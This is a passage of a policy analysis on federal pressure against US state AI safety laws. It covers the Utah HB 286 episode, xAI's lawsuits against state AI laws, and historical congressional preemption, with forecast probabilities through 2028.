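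### How a memo stopped Utah's bill

The order's greatest success against a frontier law came outside its seven instructions. In early 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, sponsored HB 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act. The bill had the same thresholds as SB 53 and similar rules on safety plans, incident reports and whistleblowers. It also required a child protection plan for chatbots with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach. A House committee approved it without dissent in late January.

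White House officials then spent two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that they offered no changes that would make it acceptable. On February 12 they wrote to the state Senate majority leader. The White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) states that the administration is "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable" bill. It makes no legal argument and explains the opposition only by referring to the president's AI agenda. Governor Spencer Cox, also a Republican, publicly objected to the interference, as KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) reported. The House majority leader still had the bill set aside, and it never received a final vote, according to Utah Public Radio (2026). The House speaker said he understood the administration's concerns.

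The White House memo probably stopped Utah's frontier AI bill. The bill had unanimous committee support but stalled within days of the memo, and Melissa McKay, an advocate for the bill, told Axios that the memo created enough confusion to doom it. Advocates have a reason to blame Washington, and bills with early support do fail for ordinary reasons. But Utah's bills on companion chatbots and deepfakes kept moving during the same weeks, as Utah News Dispatch's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* (2026) described, so legislators had not lost interest in regulating AI when they gave way on the bill the White House had singled out.

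Four months after defying the White House on AI, Fiefia won the June 23 Republican primary against a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, by 69.5% to 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Primaries depend on many things, so this is weak evidence of how Republican voters feel about AI laws, but it shows that a Republican legislator can defy the White House and still win easily. Fiefia enters the state Senate in January.

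In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis backed an "AI Bill of Rights" that passed the state Senate in March, but House Speaker Daniel Perez refused to take it up and said he shared the White House's view of state AI laws. That month, 50 Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump that they were "deeply concerned" by officials' efforts to make legislators in Utah and elsewhere abandon such bills.

### The laws that passed anyway

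In Democratic-led states the order had little visible effect. New York enacted the RAISE Act within days, and Connecticut followed with a narrower law in 2026. Illinois went further than California by requiring annual audits, and almost every legislator of both parties voted for the audits. The bill's sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed the president's threat, telling Levy, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent."

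Other states regulated narrower uses of AI. Colorado passed a law to protect minors from chatbots. National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) found that legislative activity on AI sped up between May and August, when the order's threats had been in place for months. State legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and Republicans sponsored some of them, according to an expert Levy interviewed. The industry's own survey, summarized by Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, also found interest in both parties. (A trade group that wants Congress to preempt state laws has reason to stress how many there are.)

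These counts can't show what would have happened without the order. Some legislators may have written milder bills to avoid a fight, and the counts leave out bills that nobody introduced. Levy reports that states had moved to more targeted laws, but attributes the shift to governors' objections to earlier, broader bills. The order does not seem to have stopped states that wanted a frontier law and had no party loyalty to the president.

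### Why the same threat works in some states and not others

A threat to withhold grants affects a small rural state more. New Hampshire's $200 million comes to roughly $140 per resident, compared with about $50 in Michigan. Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, whom Bullock quotes, argued during the 2025 moratorium fight that smaller conservative states with tight budgets need BEAD money, while California and New York can do without it and keep enforcing their laws.

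Political incentives also give Republicans more reason than Democrats to yield to federal pressure. A governor in a strongly Democratic state can gain votes by defying Trump, even if the state loses some federal money. A Republican legislator may need the president's endorsement or fear a primary opponent who has it. Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump's AI 'framework' order* (2026) reports that lawmakers aligned with the administration may be more likely to take its threats seriously.

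In Utah and Florida, party ties seem to have mattered more than money. The Utah memo did not mention grants, and NTIA had not released the non-deployment funds to anyone. A well-off Republican state can therefore give in to pressure that a poorer Democratic one resists. Someone judging a state law should look first at who governs the state and how firmly they support the law, and then at the grants.

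Fewer states now have Republican governments. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats took full control of six more states in November and won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Democratic attorneys general are less likely than Republican ones to support a federal lawsuit.

### The administration's turn toward frontier oversight

In February the White House called Utah's bill unfixable, but by May, after Anthropic's Mythos model had raised concerns, it was considering stricter measures of its own. One idea was to require government clearance before a company releases certain frontier models, a requirement that Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared to drug approval. The Commerce Department's AI center began signing voluntary agreements with developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities. On June 2 the president signed an order on the security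 of advanced AI.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Illinois will also require an outside auditor starting in 2028, so the accord brings a similar check forward by a year for most of the companies covered by the state laws. But the accord is voluntary. It doesn't give attorneys general the power to fine companies that break it, and it doesn't bind developers that didn't sign.

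The turn seems to have eased the pressure on frontier laws somewhat. An administration that asks companies to hire auditors would have difficulty calling an audit law an extreme burden, and the Justice Department's new task force has other priorities. Trump's position on who should regulate has changed less. His March framework opposes state laws that regulate how companies develop models, and the October memo still asks the department to support AI legislation "without burdensome regulation". The accord may also help opponents of a state bill, who can now say that Washington is already dealing with the problem. Fiefia could test this by bringing back HB 286 in 2027.

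### The range for state retreat

The figures below are judgments based on a short record, and they run through 2028, when Trump's term is almost over. The first two columns of percentages give the chance that a state retreats on a frontier safety law it has enacted. The last gives the chance that federal pressure stops a frontier bill that would otherwise have become law.

| Type of state | Enacted law: range | Enacted law: single figure | Bill stopped |
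|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic-led, with firm support for the law (California, New York, Illinois) | 1–4% | 2% | Under 5% |
| Divided government, or a governor who doubts the law | 4–12% | 7% | 10–25% |
| Republican-led | 10–25% | 15% | 30–60% |

The preemption discount should include only the figures for enacted laws. The chance that the White House stops a bill lowers the odds that a campaign succeeds. An estimator who has already lowered those odds for White House opposition would count it twice by also including it in the discount.

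In the first group, no state is known to have retreated on a frontier law after a year of federal threats. The 2% allows for a settlement or budget deal that weakens one provision, such as the audit. The evidence for the second group comes mainly from Colorado, which rewrote its AI Act during a federal lawsuit. Governor Jared Polis had disliked the act since signing it, so federal pressure was only part of the reason for the rewrite.

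No Republican-led state has enacted a frontier law on the California model, so the third row is the least certain. What happened in Utah and Florida suggests that a frontier bill in a Republican-led state has a poor chance once the White House opposes it. An enacted law should be safer, because legislators who passed it over that opposition have already shown they will take the political risk. Texas let its AI statute, which is narrower than Colorado's original act, take effect on January 1, 2026, three weeks after Trump signed the order.

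These ranges should rise if Commerce publishes a list that includes a frontier AI law, or if NTIA's guidance bars a state from receiving its share of the $21 billion. For a small state with a reluctant governor, a formal cutoff could double the risk. For California, it would probably add a point or two and lead to a lawsuit.

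## How state AI laws fare in court

A company or the Justice Department can sue to block a state law, but only on legal grounds. No company appears to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois act, so no court has ruled on a frontier safety law. The best evidence comes from three suits by Elon Musk's company xAI against other state AI laws, and from a November 2026 ruling on California's climate disclosure laws.

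| State law | What it regulates | Suit filed | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Discrimination by AI systems | April 2026 | Legislature replaced it in May, before any ruling |
| Minnesota HF 1606 | AI tools that make fake nude images of real people | July 2026 | Blocked during the appeal |
| California AB 2013 | Publication of training-data summaries | December 2025 | In force; appeal pending |
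| California SB 253 and SB 261 | Publication of emissions and climate risks | January 2024 | SB 253 in force in part; SB 261 blocked |

The challengers in these cases relied mainly on four legal theories. Only the First Amendment's limit on compelled speech poses much danger to a frontier AI law, and it threatens requirements to publish risk assessments far more than requirements to report incidents.

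### The dormant commerce clause

None of the three frontier laws favors local businesses, so a challenger would have to rely on the test for neutral laws from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). The Supreme Court held that a neutral law fails if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". It struck down an Arizona order that required a grower to pack its Arizona cantaloupes inside the state, which was meant to protect the reputation of Arizona fruit. The grower already packed them 31 miles away in California and would have had to spend about $200,000 on a second plant.

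The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz applied this test to state AI laws in September 2025. In Bullock's summary, the firm argued that laws like the RAISE Act are unlikely to make a state's residents much safer, so little justifies the burden they place on companies elsewhere.

Bullock expects courts to reject this argument. Whether a safety law works is a policy judgment, and a judge who adopted the firm's view would be overruling a legislature that passed the bill by a wide margin. In *Pike*, the Court pointed out that Arizona was not regulating safety, a field where the Court had long accepted local rules. Bullock also relies on *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), about California's ban on pork from crated pigs, in which Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that such choices usually belong to "the people and their elected representatives".

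The pork producers came closer to winning than that account suggests. All nine justices agreed that a state law is not invalid merely because it has large effects in other states. But five thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce. The producers lost because one of those five, Justice Amy Coney Barrett, saw no way for a judge to weigh economic costs against the moral and health benefits that California claimed. A majority also left the *Pike* test in place.

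Even so, a frontier AI law is harder to challenge in court than the pork rule, which pork producers said would force farms across the country to rebuild their barns. SB 53 requires the kind of safety documents that, according to Bullock, every frontier developer already writes and publishes.

The argument is stronger when a state law makes companies change the model itself, because a developer usually sells the same model everywhere. National Law Review (2026) reports that xAI used the argument against Colorado's act, saying the act covered any system that affected even one Colorado resident and might require retraining Grok for the whole country. If someone sued over a frontier law, the argument would have perhaps a 2% chance of success.

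### Conflict with existing federal law

Unless Congress passes a new AI statute, a challenger relying on implied preemption has to show that a state law conflicts with an existing federal one. A federal court in New York found such a conflict in September 2026, when it struck down the state's Climate Change Superfund Act, which sought $75 billion from energy producers for past production. According to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026), the court held that the Clean Air Act provides the exclusive framework for regulating air pollution that crosses state lines. No federal statute provides an exclusive framework for regulating AI development.

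Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, is more of a threat to state AI laws. In August 2025 a federal judge relied on it to strike down a California law that made large platforms remove or label deceptive election deepfakes. But Section 230 protects companies that host other people's content, so it doesn't help a developer that has to publish its own safety procedures.

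The FTC's proposed statement on truthful outputs would add another such argument, also against laws on what models produce. For a frontier law, the most likely source of conflict is a future federal rule on incident reports, but the three acts let state officials accept an equivalent federal standard. The chance that a court finds SB 53 preempted by existing federal law is therefore 1% or less.

### Compelled speech

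The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people and companies speak as well as its power to silence them. A law that makes a developer publish a safety framework compels speech in the literal sense. The outcome of a challenge would depend largely on which of three tests the judges chose:

- Strict scrutiny applies to most compelled speech. The state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses.
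- Intermediate scrutiny, from *Central Hudson* (1980), applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- The most lenient test, from *Zauderer* (1985), covers purely factual and uncontroversial information about what a company sells. The state wins unless the disclosure is unjustified or unduly burdensome.

The appeals ruling most relevant to a challenge against SB 53 is *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. On November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled in that case on two climate laws. SB 253 requires companies with over $1 billion in revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires those with over $500 million to report publicly on their climate-related financial risks every two years.

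The judges assessed each reporting duty by the kind of statement it required, as National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) explains. They treated a company's own emissions, and those from the energy it buys, as facts relevant to its business dealings, so SB 253's duty to report them concerned commercial speech and survived intermediate scrutiny. They considered emissions by suppliers and customers too remote from the company's own operations, so the duty to report those faced strict scrutiny and probably fails. SB 261 probably fails too, because it requires "predictive, subjective, and potentially ideological judgments" about climate risk and business strategy. The vote was 2–1, and the dissenting judge would have blocked all of SB 253 as well.

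A developer suing over SB 53 would compare it with SB 261. The risk summaries that SB 53 requires contain predictions about a subject on which experts disagree, and the leaked draft of the president's order shows that the subject is politically contested too. The developer could also argue that the summaries aren't commercial speech at all, because someone choosing a chatbot subscription learns little from a test of whether the model helps to make nerve gas.

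California has good answers to a First Amendment challenge. SB 53 lets each company choose its own methods and describe them in its own words, and it doesn't require anyone to declare that a model is dangerous. Businesses that build products on a model have reason to care whether it can escape its operator's control. Even under strict scrutiny, preventing mass deaths is a more compelling interest than informing investors, and the act places its main duties on only a few very large companies.

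Confidentiality alone does not protect SB 53's requirement to report on in-house use from a legal challenge. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California rule that required online businesses to report on whether their services could expose children to harmful content, even though only the state received the reports. But that rule concerned speech that children might see, while SB 53's reports on in-house use concern what a model might do inside the company.

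The table applies these rulings to each duty in the frontier laws. Each percentage is a subjective estimate of the chance that a court blocks the duty if someone sues over it.

| Duty | What the company has to state | Closest ruling | Chance of a block if someone sues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summaries of risk assessments | Predictions about its models | SB 261, blocked | 25% |
| Confidential reports on in-house risks | Predictions, sent only to the state | Children's online safety rule, blocked | 20% |
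| Published safety framework | Its own procedures | Between SB 253 and SB 261 | 15% |
| Independent audit (Illinois) | Whether it followed the law and its own procedures | Between SB 253 and SB 261 | 10% |
| Incident reports | Facts about an event | SB 253 on own emissions, upheld | 5% |
| Whistleblower protections | Little | None; the rules mainly govern treatment of employees | 2% |

A Ninth Circuit ruling would bind federal courts in California but not in New York or Illinois, which are in other circuits. If the Supreme Court took up the climate case or a similar one, its ruling would apply to all three laws.

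### Equal protection and the Colorado case

The Fourteenth Amendment's equal protection clause bars states from treating people differently by race or sex without a very strong justification. It entered AI litigation on April 9, 2026, when xAI challenged Colorado's SB 24-205, a 2024 act that required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or health care. xAI also raised free speech, commerce clause and vagueness claims.

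On April 24 the Justice Department moved to join the suit. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* calls this the administration's first litigation move to limit states' power to regulate AI. The department made two equal protection arguments. It said the act made companies liable for statistical disparities alone, which would force them to discriminate on purpose to even out the numbers. It also said the act authorized discrimination by exempting systems used to increase diversity. Colorado could have replied that the act's definition covered only "unlawful" differential treatment or impact, so the act added no new ban.

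No judge resolved the dispute. On April 27 a magistrate judge suspended enforcement of the act until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction, which the company had not yet filed. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, and xAI had jointly asked for the pause because the legislature might change the act. The order, from the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026), refers to "any legislation that may replace or amend" the act. Legislators then passed a replacement by 57–6 in the House and 34–1 in the Senate, according to LawFuel (2026). Governor Polis signed it on May 14, before the original act was due to take effect on June 30.

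Colorado's new AI law drops the duty of care against discrimination. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) describes the remaining provisions, which cover notices, record-keeping and consumer rights when an automated tool "materially influences" an important decision about someone. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's suit delays it. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes that the rewrite removed many of the provisions xAI had challenged, which may leave the court with little to decide.

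Colorado was already retreating from the act, and the lawsuit probably sped that up. Polis had publicly supported the federal moratorium, and legislators had postponed the act in August 2025, eight months before anyone sued. Weiser had opposed the moratorium, but he still agreed to suspend enforcement. A lawsuit gives state officials a reason to drop laws they dislike and to wait on laws they support.

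No court ordered Colorado's change, so it counts as a state retreat. The 7% given earlier for states with a doubtful governor already covers such losses, and the court estimates below exclude them.

The Justice Department's equal protection argument against Colorado's law would not carry over to a frontier law such as SB 53, which sorts companies by computing power and revenue. A court would require only a rational reason for that. The department also could not join a suit against SB 53 the way it joined the Colorado suit, under a section of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers only equal protection claims over traits such as race and sex. It would have to bring its own suit or ask a judge for permission to join someone else's.

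### Minnesota's ban on "nudification"

Minnesota's HF 1606 bars operators of websites, apps and software from letting users turn a photo of an identifiable person into a realistic nude image. Penalties run up to $500,000, and victims can sue. A company is liable whether or not it knew what a user was doing, as xAI pointed out in its complaint. The state Senate passed the bill unanimously, and all but one House member supported it.

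xAI sued three days before the law took effect on August 1, calling it an overbroad ban based on the content of speech. The Justice Department filed a statement on August 18 that took no side on an injunction. As Constantin (2026), in *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban*, reports, it argued that the law reaches further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry.

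On September 4, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law. CBS News' *Minnesota's AI nudification ban can go into effect during Musk lawsuit* reports that he found xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, and that the public interest tipped "steeply in favor of the State". The reasons it reports had little to do with free speech.

On October 2 the Eighth Circuit, the appeals court for Minnesota and nearby states, granted xAI an injunction pending appeal. CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* reports that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. The judges may have thought the law was unconstitutional, or only that Frank was wrong about the delay and the harm.

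The order is still some evidence against the law, since appeals judges normally consider who is likely to win before they grant such a request. In a similar case over California's climate law SB 261, the Ninth Circuit blocked the law during an appeal in November 2025, with a one-page order that gave no explanation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. A year later the court held that SB 261 was probably unconstitutional. One such case proves little, but Minnesota's law now looks more likely than not to lose at least in part.

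Minnesota's experience also shows that broad support protects a law much less in court than in Congress. The 2025 moratorium failed partly because both parties wanted to keep laws on children's safety and deepfakes, and HF 1606 is popular for the same reasons. But a judge who finds that a law restricts speech because of its content must apply strict scrutiny, no matter how many legislators voted for the law. A frontier transparency law avoids this risk because it bans no output.

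### California's training-data law

AB 2013 requires training-data summaries that cover twelve topics, such as who owns the data, whether it includes personal information and when the company collected it. xAI sued over the law on December 29, 2025, three days before it took effect.

In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013. He treated the training-data summaries the law requires as commercial speech because they help customers compare models, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). xAI argued that California was trying to influence the views its models express, but the judge found nothing in the statute to support that. Someone might simply want to know whether a model was trained on medical data before relying on it for medical questions.

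He then applied intermediate scrutiny. He might have been inclined to find that AB 2013 met the lenient *Zauderer* test, but the Supreme Court has seldom used that test outside misleading advertising. California's win was also provisional. He wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of prevailing, and that later evidence might show that the summaries are of little use to consumers.

xAI's other claims did worse. It argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague to follow. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* (2026) reports that the judge accepted that training data could be a trade secret but found xAI's account of its own data too general. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries, which made it harder to argue that compliance was impossible or ruinous. These claims would be weaker still against SB 53, which lets companies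 redact trade secrets from what they publish.

The appeal depends mainly on which legal test the court applies. xAI, now named SpaceXAI, wants strict scrutiny. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes the state calling the summaries "classic commercial speech". Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for the company could undo the disclosure duties in SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act.

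That outcome looks unlikely. At the November 18 hearing, the judges seemed skeptical of xAI's case and cited their court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate (Atkins 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which signed a brief for California's side, told Transformer that xAI's chance of winning was "probably pretty low". His group is trying to rally support for the law, so it has little reason to play down the threat. The court had published no decision by November 28 (Popular AI 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

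A ruling for California would help SB 53 less than a ruling for xAI would hurt it. If the Ninth Circuit upholds AB 2013 because training data, like a company's own emissions, is a fact about the past, SB 53's requirements for frameworks and incident reports would be on safer legal ground. But a developer could still argue that a forecast of catastrophic risk is more like the climate-risk reports that SB 261 requires.

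### What raises and lowers the risk

A law is most at risk in court when it controls what a model may produce. Minnesota's ban does so directly, and xAI said Colorado's act did so in effect, by making it retrain Grok to fit the state's view of fairness. Disclosure duties are vulnerable when they make a company take a position on a disputed social question or predict the future. The risk also rises when a duty extends to conduct the company does not control, as in the Ninth Circuit's treatment of supplier emissions, or to conduct in other states, as in xAI's commerce clause claim against Colorado.

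The duties that are safest in court require a company to report facts about its own operations. Drafters can lower the risk further by letting companies redact trade secrets, limiting the law to the largest developers and making it severable, as the frontier laws do. They can also state in the law why customers need the information, since the commercial speech argument depends on that. A sponsor worried about the published risk summaries could require companies to report only which tests they ran and the results, rather than an overall judgment of how dangerous the model is.

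### Estimates through 2028

The estimates separate the chance that someone sues from the chance that a court then blocks at least one main duty, even temporarily.

| Kind of state law | Someone sues | Court blocks a main duty, if sued | Chance through 2028 | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier transparency law | 30% | 30% | 9% | 4–15% |
| Law on model outputs | 50% | 60% | 30% | 15–50% |

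xAI is almost certainly a large frontier developer under SB 53, yet it has sued California over a different law and left this one alone for eleven months. That is why the chance of a suit in the first row is only 30%. The chance that a court strikes down a whole frontier law is about 1%, because the three acts are severable. For a single duty, the estimator should multiply the 30% by the figure in the table of duties. Public risk summaries then have about a 7.5% chance of a block and incident reports 1.5%.

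The range in the second row is based on a handful of cases. Courts have blocked Minnesota's ban and struck down California's rule on election deepfakes, and Colorado replaced its act before a ruling. All of these laws were challenged in court, but many state deepfake laws have not been. A narrow ban on sexual images of children belongs near the bottom of the range, and a rule on political content near the top.

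A court block usually weakens a state AI law less than a federal ban on such laws would. Under *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a federal court generally cannot grant an injunction wider than the suing party needs, and in its appeal over AB 2013, xAI asks the court to stop California from enforcing the law against xAI. A similar win over SB 53 would leave that act in force against Anthropic, Google and OpenAI until they also sued or the state gave up. Cases are also slow. Business groups challenged California's climate laws in January 2024, and the Ninth Circuit first blocked SB 261 about 22 months later. But Minnesota's law lost its protection two months after it took effect.

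xAI's habit of suing just before a law starts makes late December the time to watch for a suit over the RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. New York seems ready to defend it. Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to lead its enforcement on November 17, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026), so a settlement like the pause in Colorado is unlikely. If the winter passes without a suit, the chance of one should fall from 30% to about 20% for that act.

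The AB 2013 decision will matter more. There is perhaps a 10% chance that the Ninth Circuit applies strict scrutiny to the training-data summaries the law requires. More companies would then sue, and the chance that SB 53 loses one of its main duties by the end of 2028 would rise to about 30%. If the court upholds AB 2013 as a regulation of commercial speech, that chance would fall to about 7%.

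## Checking the estimate against past overrides and forecasts

The estimates so far put the chance of a moratorium through 2028 at 2%, of a ceiling at 12% and of a floor at 6%. They come from studying who has the votes in the current fight, what each bill covers and what the president might sign. Forecasts built this way tend to neglect how similar fights ended, so past overrides of state law are a useful check. Prediction markets are a weaker check because few people have traded on the relevant questions.

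### When Congress overrode the states

In September 2003 California enacted SB 186, which would have banned unsolicited commercial email to anyone in the state who had not agreed to receive it, starting on January 1, 2004. *Spam Gets Canned* (Archie, 2003) recounts that marketers pressed Congress to act before that date. President George W. Bush signed the CAN-SPAM Act on December 16, and California's ban never took effect. More than 35 states already had anti-spam laws, according to Dorsey & Whitney's *New Federal Antispam Law* (2004), and the federal act overrode those that conflicted with it. The federal rule was weaker than California's because it let companies email anyone until the person opted out.

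CAN-SPAM's savings clause spared state laws against false or deceptive email. Judges disagreed for years about what it covered, and some thought it saved only claims that met the strict requirements for traditional fraud. In *Hypertouch v. ValueClick*, a trial court threw out a small email provider's suit on that ground, and a California appeals court revived the claims in 2011 (*CA Appeals Court*, 2011, on Eric Goldman's blog). By then, the part of California's law that Congress meant to leave alone had been in doubt for seven years. Disputes over a savings clause in an AI statute could cause a similar delay.

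Vermont's law on genetically modified food lasted slightly longer. The state passed it in 2014, and it required labels from July 1, 2016. On July 29, President Barack Obama signed a federal law canceling it. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) calls the federal standard far weaker. The standard let companies use a scannable code instead of words on the package, and it did not become mandatory until 2022, so for more than five years neither government required a label.

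No other state had such a law in force in 2016, but Connecticut and Maine had passed laws that would start once enough other states joined them, and about half the states had similar proposals pending. Fu and Phillips-Robins argue that one unusual state law moves Congress only if it also has real flaws and a good chance of becoming the national standard. Vermont's law met both conditions, because experts broadly agreed that the foods posed no extra risk and companies expected other states to copy it. The frontier laws fit this pattern less well because they are nearly identical and the companies they cover already write most of the required documents.

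The third case most resembles a moratorium. In October 1998 Congress barred states from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years and created no federal tax in their place. It renewed the ban repeatedly, once after letting it lapse for more than a year, and made it permanent in February 2016. States that already taxed internet access could keep doing so until June 2020. Zimmerman (2007), in *Congressional Preemption During the George W. Bush Administration*, found that the two extensions passed between 2001 and 2005 cost the states billions of dollars in revenue.

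If a federal AI ban were due to expire after three or five years, an estimate that covers a longer period should still include a substantial chance of renewal. But the 1998 ban also shows that Congress may spare existing state laws. Congress did something similar in 1967, when it barred states from setting their own vehicle emission limits but let California, which had acted first, apply for waivers.

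The internet tax ban is an exception. Fu and Phillips-Robins find that Congress rarely preempts state law without a federal replacement. They add that the Supreme Court does not let Congress simply forbid states to legislate, and requires a federal scheme that regulates private actors. The Airline Deregulation Act met this requirement because it gives airlines a right to operate free of certain state rules, so the Court might uphold a carefully drafted AI ban too. This history supports a much lower estimate for a moratorium than for a replacement statute.

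Two of these overrides came within weeks of a state law taking effect, when the threat of new costs was most immediate. SB 53 took effect eleven months ago, and the RAISE Act will take effect on January 1, 2027, before the new Congress meets. Illinois's audit duty is more exposed because it begins in January 2028, in the middle of the next Congress. Still, companies that have promised the White House to hire outside auditors have less reason to push for a quick override than the email marketers did.

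### When Congress tried and failed

The Carnegie Endowment calls digital privacy the nearest precedent for the AI fight. After California's Consumer Privacy Act took effect in January 2020, companies asked for one national standard. In July 2022 a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2, but the bill never reached the floor. It would have displaced most state privacy laws, and members from California, including Speaker Nancy Pelosi, objected that it would weaken protections their constituents already had. In April 2024 the chairs of the House and Senate commerce committees, one from each party, released a second bill, the American Privacy Rights Act. The House committee canceled its vote that June. The Carnegie Endowment attributes the failure of these efforts to disagreement over preemption. California's act has now been in force for almost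 seven years.

The failure to override state privacy laws shows that bipartisan agreement on the substance is not enough when a large state stands to lose something it values. California would lose less under H.R. 9925, since most of the bill's federal duties match or exceed those in SB 53. The frontier laws are also newer and protect fewer people directly, so fewer voters would notice losing them. Both differences make an override more likely than it was for privacy.

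Other failures attracted less attention. According to the *Database of Congressional Preemption of State Laws and Regulations*, compiled at the request of Representative Henry Waxman, the House passed bills in 2004 and 2005 that would have overridden state spyware laws, but neither became law. A bill to make food safety warnings uniform came out of a Senate committee in 2000 and passed the House in 2006, but it did not become law either.

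| Subject | Federal attempt | What happened to state law | Federal replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Law signed December 2003 | California's ban never took effect | Weaker opt-out rule |
| Genetically modified food | Law signed July 2016 | Vermont's law ended after four weeks | Weaker labeling rule, mandatory from 2022 |
| Internet access taxes | Ban from 1998, permanent in 2016 | New taxes barred; old ones allowed until 2020 | None |
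| Privacy | Bills failed in 2022 and 2024 | California's law in force since 2020 | None |
| Spyware | House passed bills in 2004 and 2005 | State laws stood | None |
| Food safety warnings | Bills failed in 2000 and 2006 | State laws stood | None |

### How the comparison group changes the answer

Congress often preempts state law. The Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations' *Federal Statutory Preemption of State and Local Authority* (1992), written by Joseph Zimmerman and Sharon Lawrence, counted 439 significant preemption statutes since 1789, 30 of them from before 1900. Congress enacted 47 in the 1960s, 108 in the 1970s and 100 in the 1980s, which is about 20 per two-year Congress in the last two of those decades. Zimmerman's later *Innovative Congressional Minimum Standards Preemption Statutes* put the total at more than 700.

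These totals depend on what each author counts. Zimmerman found 64 preemption acts from 2001 to 2005, including five that only extended expiring ones. Waxman's database has 27 for a slightly longer period. The commission left out most later amendments to preemption statutes and warned that many preemptions are buried in long bills on other subjects.

The next Congress will very probably preempt some state law, but most preemption clauses concern matters like banking, liability or the forfeiture of assets, so high totals are almost no evidence about AI. A better comparison is how many of the bills that contained preemption clauses became law.

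Finlayson, Hall and Lex (2001), in *Preemptions in Federal Legislation in the 106th Congress*, identified 80 bills with explicit preemptions that the Congressional Budget Office reviewed in 1999 and 2000. Committees had approved nearly all of them. The 80 include some bills more than once, because the office reviewed several versions of them. Of the 580 laws enacted, 23 had such clauses. Waxman's database, which covers January 2001 to mid-2006, contains 57 bills that passed at least one chamber, of which 27 became law.

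| Comparison group | Became law |
|---|---|
| All bills introduced in recent Congresses | About 2% |
| Preemption bills, mostly approved by a committee, 1999–2000 | 23 of 80, or 29% |
| Preemption bills passed by at least one chamber, 2001 to mid-2006 | 27 of 57, or 47% |

Advocates on either side can pick the row that suits their argument. H.R. 9925 has been introduced but has had no committee vote, so it belongs between the first two rows. The 2% figure is too low even for a bill at that stage, because Congress often moves a bill's text into a larger bill, and the original then counts as a failure. Seven of the 23 laws from 1999 and 2000 were spending or defense bills, as were seven of the 27 in the later period. About a quarter of successful preemptions were therefore enacted in bills that Congress had to pass anyway, so the defense bill is worth watching every autumn.

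The table also doesn't show that some attempts were repeated. A House committee approved a spam bill with a preemption clause in 2000, a Senate committee approved another in 2002, and CAN-SPAM became law in 2003. A limit on class action lawsuits in state courts passed the House in 2002 and 2003 and became law in 2005. The two AI attempts of 2025 and the bills of 2026 could likewise be early steps toward a preemption law that Congress eventually passes.

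For an estimate through 2028, a two-year Congress is the most useful unit. Among the six subjects in the earlier table, a preemption bill got at least as far as a committee or subcommittee vote in 11 Congresses: three for spam, one each for internet taxes and food labels, and two each for privacy, spyware and food warnings. Three of the 11 attempts (27%) produced a law. Famous fights may not be typical, so the rate should also be checked on longer lists. Adding the laws on electronic signatures in 2000 and credit reporting in 2003 raises it to 5 of 13, or 38%. Also adding the failed bills of 1999 and 2000 on encryption, databases and online gambling lowers it to 5 of 16, or 31%.

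All three of the original successes removed state rules stricter than the federal ones, so the comparable estimate for AI is the 14% chance of either a moratorium or a ceiling, about half the historical rate. One reason for the difference is that the historical cases had passed a committee vote, while a Democratic chair may never hold a vote on a ceiling on state frontier laws. If the chance of a vote is 50%, 27% falls to about 14%, and 38% falls to 19%.

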